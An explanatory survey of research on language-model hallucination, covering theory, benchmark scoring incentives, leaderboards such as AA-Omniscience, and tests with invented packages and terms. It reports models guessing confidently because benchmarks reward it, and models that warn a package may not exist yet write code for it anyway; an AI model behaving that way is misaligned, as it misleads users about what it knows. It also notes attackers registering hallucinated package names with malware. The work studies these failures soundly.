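Some errors occur because the model cannot represent the relevant pattern. A trigram model, common in the 1980s, chooses each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can use only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences about women and men are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Modern models have similar trouble counting letters because they process tokens rather than single letters. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better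 model can avoid such errors without learning new facts.

### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 more. Miao and Kearns counted a generated record as a hallucination if it matched no true record, whether in the training sample or left out of it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

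This is only half the singleton rate, but it is compatible with the theorem, because miscalibration also rose and the theorem subtracts it. The experiment supports the direction of the relationship better than its exact size. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients changed considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they didn't try to check the inequality strictly. The *Nature* paper describes the results as largely corroborating the theorem. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) suggests that one could estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts of its training data, but such an estimate would be rough because the coefficients vary so much.

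The design also has a confound. The number of records was fixed at 10,000, so more repetition meant fewer different facts. The models trained at low singleton rates therefore had less to learn, which may explain some of their advantage.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. To test the calibration term, they repeated a small part of the training data. This makes a model overconfident about the repeated examples and so worsens its calibration, which, according to the theorem, makes a lower hallucination rate possible. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

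The benefit depended on when the facts were repeated, which the theorem doesn't explain. Late repetition reduced hallucination in the T5 models but increased it in the GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% with early repetition. Repeating facts both early and late helped neither group of models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. The paper's listed reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", are evidently Kalai and Vempala, who devised the theory being tested.

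"Hallucination" has a narrow meaning in this line of work. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 framework has no standard of truth other than the source of the training data. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even if the statement is true.

### Errors about facts in the training data

The theorem gives a minimum error rate, which models can greatly exceed. For example, models often invent references to books and articles, even though the singleton rate for references should be low, because most appear repeatedly on authors' web pages, on publication servers and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models store information, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

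The reference experiment by Smith and colleagues fits this explanation, because the larger Llama model gave far fewer unverifiable references than the smaller one. If the two models learned from much the same text, the singleton rate was the same for both and can't account for the difference.

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), then at Google DeepMind, studied errors of this kind under controlled conditions in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on triples from Google's graph. They then gave each model a subject and a relation, had it supply the object, and counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched no object in the data. Every fact appeared once per pass through the data, so they knew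 exactly how often a model had seen it.

On a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training reduced hallucination. Getting the rate down to 5% on facts the model had seen took at least 20 passes through the data and a model about ten times larger than the size then considered best for that amount of text. Developers then usually made one pass or a few. Adding facts increased the error rate at a given model size and number of passes, because the model had more to memorise. Ordinary text behaves differently, probably because it repeats many facts and contains patterns that don't need memorising.

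After 20 or more training passes, models began to do worse on facts they had not seen, and no model got its error rate on those facts below 50%. Choosing only the most probable answer cut errors on seen facts from about 5% to 1.5% in the best model. But many questions had several right answers, such as the tracks on an album, and the model gave fewer of them with this method. Hron and colleagues note that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

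Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag hallucinated answers, and the detectors did worse on larger models. Their measure combined precision (the share of flagged answers that are really wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the detector flags). Precision falls when errors become rarer, even if each error is as easy to spot as before. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 94% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% are wrong, that drops to 46%. The result shows that a warning about a larger model's answer was more likely to be a false alarm. It doesn't prove that the larger models' errors were individually harder to recognise, because Hron and colleagues did not correct for the effect of rarer errors beyond their choice of measure.

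These models were tiny by today's standards, and lists of triples are a poor substitute for ordinary language. The experiment is still useful because it separates facts a model never saw from facts it saw but failed to learn.

### Why models that can abstain still guess

The theorem is about pretrained models that imitate text. Instruction tuning can teach a model to abstain, so hallucination isn't inevitable. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Its output is very different from ordinary text, so its δ is large and the bound doesn't require it to make any errors.

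A large δ is not a defect in such a program, because δ measures how far the output departs from the training text. Obituary writers rarely write "I don't know when she was born", so a tuned model that declines whenever an answer's probability is low could have a large δ even if it estimated every probability perfectly. The later small versions of GPT-5 already declined nearly all the questions they couldn't answer among Li's hardest.

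Many other models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers compare them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better choice even for a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. The same is true for a model that can search the web, whenever the search fails to settle the question.

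A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L):

| Points lost for a wrong answer (L) | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. These nine include GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

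The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select models that guess because they use these scores to choose data, designs and finished models, but they did not trace such choices at any company. Developers also reward answers directly during training, and those rewards can favour guessing in the same way.

### One instruction, two different models

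SimpleQA illustrates the conflict between accuracy and abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes an ideal model as one that doesn't answer a question when it isn't confident, but developers often report accuracy as the main result.

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on the whole benchmark. They asked the questions first without further instructions and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

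| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |

Without the note, o4-mini is more accurate, as in OpenAI's earlier figures. With it, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score came from abstaining, not from knowing less. The note also raises GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate from 25% to 98%. A low hallucination rate can therefore reflect how a model responds to a particular prompt as well as what it knows.

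GPT-5-mini guessed on another 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right. Its earlier decisions to abstain were sensible under any scoring rule that deducts more than about a tenth of a point per error.

### Telling models what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in benchmark questions, a method they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with negative marking. They tested the idea on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

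The experiment asked which way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. The method has a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. Each cell shows the average score per question without the method and then with it:

| | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
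|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers for all four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rates, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. The method removes about two thirds of the errors for these two models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

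With a penalty of one point, the method raises every score whether or not the penalty appears in the question, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Including it in the question also raises scores without the method, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, because the models then adjust on their own.

The third column doesn't measure the effect of the consistency check. When errors carry no penalty, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in that column come from having a second attempt.

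Stating the penalty for wrong answers did not make the models cautious enough. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the penalty rose in all cases but one. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

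In the experiment, researchers changed the prompts and scoring for models that were already trained. They didn't train any model with stated penalties, so the experiment doesn't show how much hallucination such training would remove. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which made some of the models they compared.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom say how serious a mistake would be. Expanding an acronym wrongly does little harm, while overstating how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Even a model that handles stated penalties well would have to estimate how serious an error would be in most conversations.

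## A leaderboard that scores knowledge and guessing separately

*AA-Omniscience* deducts a point for each wrong answer. Few of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined do this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched it in November 2025 and has kept adding new models to its leaderboard. At launch, even the best models gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, some leading models abstained on most of the questions they couldn't answer, while others still guessed on more than half of them.

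### The questions and the grading

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from sources such as official documentation. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, so they tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Error rates are therefore probably much higher on the benchmark than in ordinary use.

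The system also rewrote or removed unclear questions. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when Python's documentation was last changed, because the answer depends on one web page rather than knowledge of Python.

Models answer without search or other tools. They are told in the prompt to give just the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. The hallucination rates therefore show how models behave when explicitly invited to abstain. Other instructions could produce very different rates, as they did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA.

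Another language model grades the replies. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct because it is less precise than the question requires, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that mentions the right answer can still count as an abstention. In one of the grader's examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The reply says that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must mark the question as not attempted. So the benchmark counts only definite errors as hallucinations, much as Kim and colleagues recommend.

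The main result is a net score between −100 and 100:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. Since the net score is the accuracy minus the error rate, those two published figures are enough to work out the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score) ÷ (100 − accuracy)

With this one-point penalty, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

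### Model size and the first results

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers, excluding partial answers and abstentions.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Net score | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
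|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four and made the fewest errors, but its accuracy was so low that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Its definite answers were wrong about as often as those of GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are trustworthy. People also often misread a high rate as meaning that most of a model's answers are wrong. Vice had to explain that Gemini 3 Flash's 91% hallucination rate did not mean 91% of its answers were wrong, and that model was the most accurate tested up to then.

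Jackson and colleagues compared model sizes using open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters beat the larger Kimi K2 models. Jackson and colleagues attributed this to its hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

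*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev, argues that larger models guess more by comparing two open models on the June 2026 leaderboard. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94%, and GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had a rate of 28%. The post attributes the difference to training on large amounts of factual text, which supposedly teaches a model always to have an answer. The comparison shows that a model twice as large can be far more prone to guess, but it can't identify the cause, because the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

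### How the leading models came to guess less

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 with a net score of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it answered 53% of the questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis took the jump in accuracy as a sign that the model was very large, because accuracy correlates with size among models whose size is known.

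Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a 35% lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Parametric, which tests recall without search. This is compatible with an unchanged hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience*, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on.

Google's next models guessed less. Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard for April 2026 gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. By September, the rate was down to 15% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). OpenAI's models moved in the same direction. All the results in this table come from the original version of the benchmark, and rounding explains differences of a point:

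| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions and partial answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |

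From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, the error rate fell by 33 points, while accuracy fell by 3. The error rate fell because Argon abstained much more often. Greater knowledge can't explain the improvement, because Argon gave fewer right answers.

The error rate fell from 37% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 19% for GPT-6 Astra. If the hallucination rate had stayed at GPT-5.5's 86%, higher accuracy alone would have cut the error rate to 32%. The rest of the drop came from guessing less.

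Argon and Astra reached almost the same net score, but on a hundred of these questions, Astra would give 13 more right answers than Argon and 11 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check the answers.

Argon may have missed some right answers by abstaining. Its accuracy was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its error rate was 14 points lower. If the two models have equal knowledge, Argon missed about one right answer for every three errors it avoided, which is a net gain under the benchmark's scoring. But Argon is newer and may have more knowledge than its predecessor, in which case it missed more right answers. One way to measure the loss would be to run Argon again with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

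### New questions in October 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the benchmark on October 27. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and the saturated questions, which no longer separated the models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the answers. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points, and Artificial Analysis warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

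Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the original questions to 4% on the new ones, and its error rate fell from about 8% to about 2%, while its accuracy barely changed (50% to 48%). Faulty questions may explain part of the difference. If a reference answer is wrong, a correct reply counts as an error, so even a small share of such questions can inflate the measured error rate of a model that makes few real errors. The change of grader may also have contributed.

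A fall from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Google's latest models would therefore reflect changes in both the models and the test. The fall from 88% to 15% occurred on the original questions, so the revision can't explain it.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available since November 10 (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*), combines higher accuracy with a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate at the high reasoning setting, and a 4% hallucination rate at the medium setting.

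Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's current leaderboard, lists the model's accuracy as 79% and its net score as 67, so its error rate is 79 − 67 = 12%. The model did not give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

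| Version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Abstentions and partial answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max reasoning) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 18% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is inferred from its net score and hallucination rate. Opus 5.5 is more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon but has a lower net score, because it makes more than three times as many errors.

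Claude Fable 5.2 outscores Carbon because the benchmark deducts only one point for an error. Fable gives 21 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 7 more wrong ones. If the benchmark deducted about three points for each wrong answer, the two models would score the same, and with a higher penalty Carbon would score higher. Someone looking up drug doses might reasonably prefer Carbon, while someone looking for leads to check might prefer Fable.

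Fable's 57% also shows a weakness of the hallucination rate. If Fable had correctly answered the 9% of questions that it abstained from or answered partially, it would have been right on 88% and still wrong on 12%, but its hallucination rate would have been 100%, because every question it didn't get right would have been an error. As a model learns more, the denominator shrinks, so a few persistent errors can keep the rate high.

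This also affects rankings. In the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. In the example above, Fable would gain 0.9 points for its extra right answers and lose about 2.1 for its higher hallucination rate, so its index score would fall even though it knew more and made no additional errors.

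### Small models that seldom answer

Very small models have also had some of the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 leaderboard, at 1%. On the current leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, just behind the two Gemini models.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. Suppose a small model answers only four of a hundred questions, gets three right, and abstains on the rest. Its hallucination rate is 1 in 97, or about 1%, and its net score is 2. It would outscore many larger models that guess, although few people would want to use it as a reference.

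Negative net scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model* (2026) reports scores of −2 for that 15-billion-parameter model, −6 for Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, and −11 for a K2 Horizon model with 36 billion. Artificial Analysis calls knowledge a relative strength of the smallest model, but the net scores alone don't show this. A model scores −2 whether it gets 20% right and 22% wrong or 5% right and 7% wrong. The smallest model may have scored higher because it answered more questions correctly, or only because it guessed less.

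### What makes a model willing to guess

Scale clearly affects how much a model knows. The leaderboard provides much less evidence that scale determines how often a model guesses when it lacks an answer. Hallucination rates range from very low to very high among both small and large models, and Li found that they vary more between developers than with size. They can also differ sharply between successive models from one company, as they do for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have almost the same accuracy.

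Gemini 4 Carbon's rate rises from 4% to 11% when it reasons for longer, even though its size stays the same. Longer reasoning may lead the model to a plausible candidate, which it then gives as its answer, but the leaderboard data can't establish whether this is the reason. The two rates may also cover different questions.

Training choices are the most likely explanation for the larger differences between models. All the models receive the same instruction to admit ignorance, but developers reward answers and abstentions differently during training. This is an inference, because the leaderboard only records behaviour. Artificial Analysis's announcements of Google's two Gemini 4 models give the lower rates without explaining how Google achieved them. Developers of closed models also don't have to disclose parameter counts, so some of the differences between one company's models may coincide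 with changes in size.

Still, making a model larger doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from guessing, since Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro guessed on nearly every question they couldn't answer. But it seems that a large, knowledgeable model can abstain, since Gemini 4 Carbon answers more than half of these difficult questions correctly and gets only about 5% wrong. Small models can match its hallucination rate, but none of the smaller open models above comes close to its net score of 54. Size seems to help most with giving many right answers while keeping errors rare.

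### Short questions without search

The benchmark tests only short, exact answers in English, mostly based on sources from English-speaking countries. It also averages over very different subjects. At launch, GPT-5.1 had the best net score in business, Grok 4 in health and science, and Claude 4.1 Opus in the other three domains. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may also suit OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions.

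Banning search tools isolates what a model has stored, but it makes abstention look worse than it often is in practice. A chatbot with a search engine can look up an answer when it detects that it lacks one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have little stored knowledge but seldom guess, may suit this kind of work. The benchmark doesn't test whether they search at the right moments or accurately report what they find.

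## Questions about things that do not exist

Every question in *AA-Omniscience* has an answer, so a model can score higher by learning more facts. When a question is about an invented festival or software package, the right response is to point out that the thing doesn't exist, or at least that the model has no information about it. More facts help here only if they let the model detect that something is wrong with the question.

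### Impossible requests and invented packages

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could carry out as written. They gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The requests fall into three groups:

| Group | Example | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | "count the exact number of distinct elements in a stream" using a fixed amount of memory | The program must remember which values it has seen, so its memory has to grow with their number |
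| Plausible but nonexistent | "use the npm package express-fastrouter to add fast routing to an Express app" | npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, has no package of that name |
| Typos and similar traps | a misspelling of the Python package requests | The model should correct the name |

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses using a note on what was wrong with each request, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. A response that warned the user but supplied the code anyway still counted as a hallucination. Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. They also received 91 solvable requests that differed from the impossible ones by a small edit, and wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses.

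The share of hallucinated responses fell with size, but unevenly:

| Parameters | Theoretically impossible | Plausible invented names | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Much of the improvement on invented names in the last row comes from one model, MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters and hallucinated on 31% of those names. The other four large models average about 69%, barely better than the middle group, and about 94% on npm and Rust packages, slightly worse than that group. MiniMax-M3 also reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight solvable ones. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepted all 22 invented npm and Rust packages and supplied an installation command,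 configuration options and a security tip for one of them.

The cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The model with 120 billion parameters hallucinated slightly less often than the one with 20 billion on impossible requests (26% against 30%), but about as often on invented names (80% against 79%). However, the larger model uses only about 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller about 3.6 billion, so the pair may understate how much size helps with tasks that need more computation, such as working out that a request is contradictory. The pair is a better test of whether extra storage helps a model reject invented names, and the larger model was no better at this.

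The other comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. All four small models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five large ones from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues also ran the 12 smaller models with compressed weights and collected one response per prompt. Across the 17 models, the trend on invented names was weak enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Size does seem to help within some families. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of all requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version on 37%.

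No closed models were included, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested four of them, along with DeepSeek V3.2, on about 40,000 ordinary programming prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are much lower because the models made up the names themselves, so they don't show how often a closed model would accept an invented name from a user. Either kind of error can be dangerous, because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. Churilov found that about 1% of the hallucinated names had been registered within six months, at least one of them with malware.

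### Why contradictions are easier to catch than missing names

A model that has learned from textbooks why exact counting needs memory can use that principle to recognise many impossible requests, including ones it has never seen. But no general rule distinguishes real package names from invented ones. Text about software describes packages that exist and almost never lists those that don't, so a model can infer that a package doesn't exist only by not recognising its name.

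That inference is weak unless the model knows nearly the whole list. npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI, the Python registry, about 857,000, and most of them are obscure. Suppose 1% of requests name a package that doesn't exist:

| Share of requested real packages that the model recognises | Chance that an unfamiliar name is invented |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

A model that recognises 90% of real packages should treat an unfamiliar one as probably real. It still shouldn't write code for that package, because it has no information about how the package works, whether or not it exists. It can reply that it doesn't recognise the name and suggest checking the registry, which doesn't require a complete list of packages.

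This explanation fits several of the results, although Dasu and colleagues did not test it directly. Models hallucinated on only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, probably because a misspelling closely resembles a name they know well. For invented package names, the rate was 94% for npm and 63% for PyPI, which has a shorter list of packages. But it was 87% for Rust, whose registry is smaller than PyPI, so the length of the list can't be the only factor. The wording of the request also mattered. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as routine work on internal documentation and on 43% of those from someone learning the language.

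### Invented terms and events

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on 62,411 invented terms and names from medicine, science, law and public events, made by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing "nuclear" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". Jung and Gonen searched for each candidate in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded the 28% that appeared there. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample did exist, but removing these hardly changed the results.

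Each model had to say whether the thing exists, what it is, when it began or happened, and where. The last three questions presuppose that it exists. A language model then judged whether each response abstained, which included expressing doubt or asking for context. No substantive answer can be right, so the error rate and the hallucination rate are the same here. These are averages over the four questions, for samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names:

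| | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 22% | 21% |

Qwen 3 improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but on events, works and places the largest version was no better than the smallest. The larger Llama model also did worse than the smaller one, but they are different releases, so changes in training may explain part of the gap. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares three sizes of the same release, Llama 3.1, on questions about things the supplied documents never mention. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the 8-billion-parameter model made up answers to 40% of the questions,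 the 70-billion model to 50% and the 405-billion model to 27%.

Larger models may be better at interpreting an invented phrase. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, has a natural reading as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, so explaining it is not pure invention. The larger Llama model gave a meaning for 51% of the terms, compared with 26% for the smaller one. But it also gave a location for 36% of the invented events, works and places, compared with 4% for the smaller model, and being better at interpreting phrases can't explain that difference.

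Some of the smaller models may abstain more often in general. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B also abstained relatively often on common, real concepts. Jung and Gonen did not run this check on the larger versions, so the rise in hallucination with model size could reflect less caution as well as worse recognition of nonexistent concepts.

The rate differed more between developers than between most model sizes. On the full benchmark, it was 7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 73% for Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma answered North Tarrytown, New York. These results probably also apply to obscure facts, because models that abstained more on invented concepts tended to abstain more on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common real ones).

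The wording of the question had a large effect even on recent closed models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but gave a meaning for 42% when asked what they meant.

### Recognising a name and acting on it

A model can therefore have the information that a name is unfamiliar and still answer as if it knew the thing. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 19% of the hallucinated responses warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then supplied the code.

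Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified patterns of activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the 2-billion-parameter version, it refused almost every question. Strengthening the "known" pattern could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. They found these patterns in the pretrained model, but the same patterns controlled refusals in the tuned one, so instruction tuning apparently made use of an ability the model already had.

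Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a signal for familiar names switches this off. The signal can do this by mistake when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. A package name like express-fastrouter is built from familiar words, so it might cause the same kind of mistake, but neither study tested package names.

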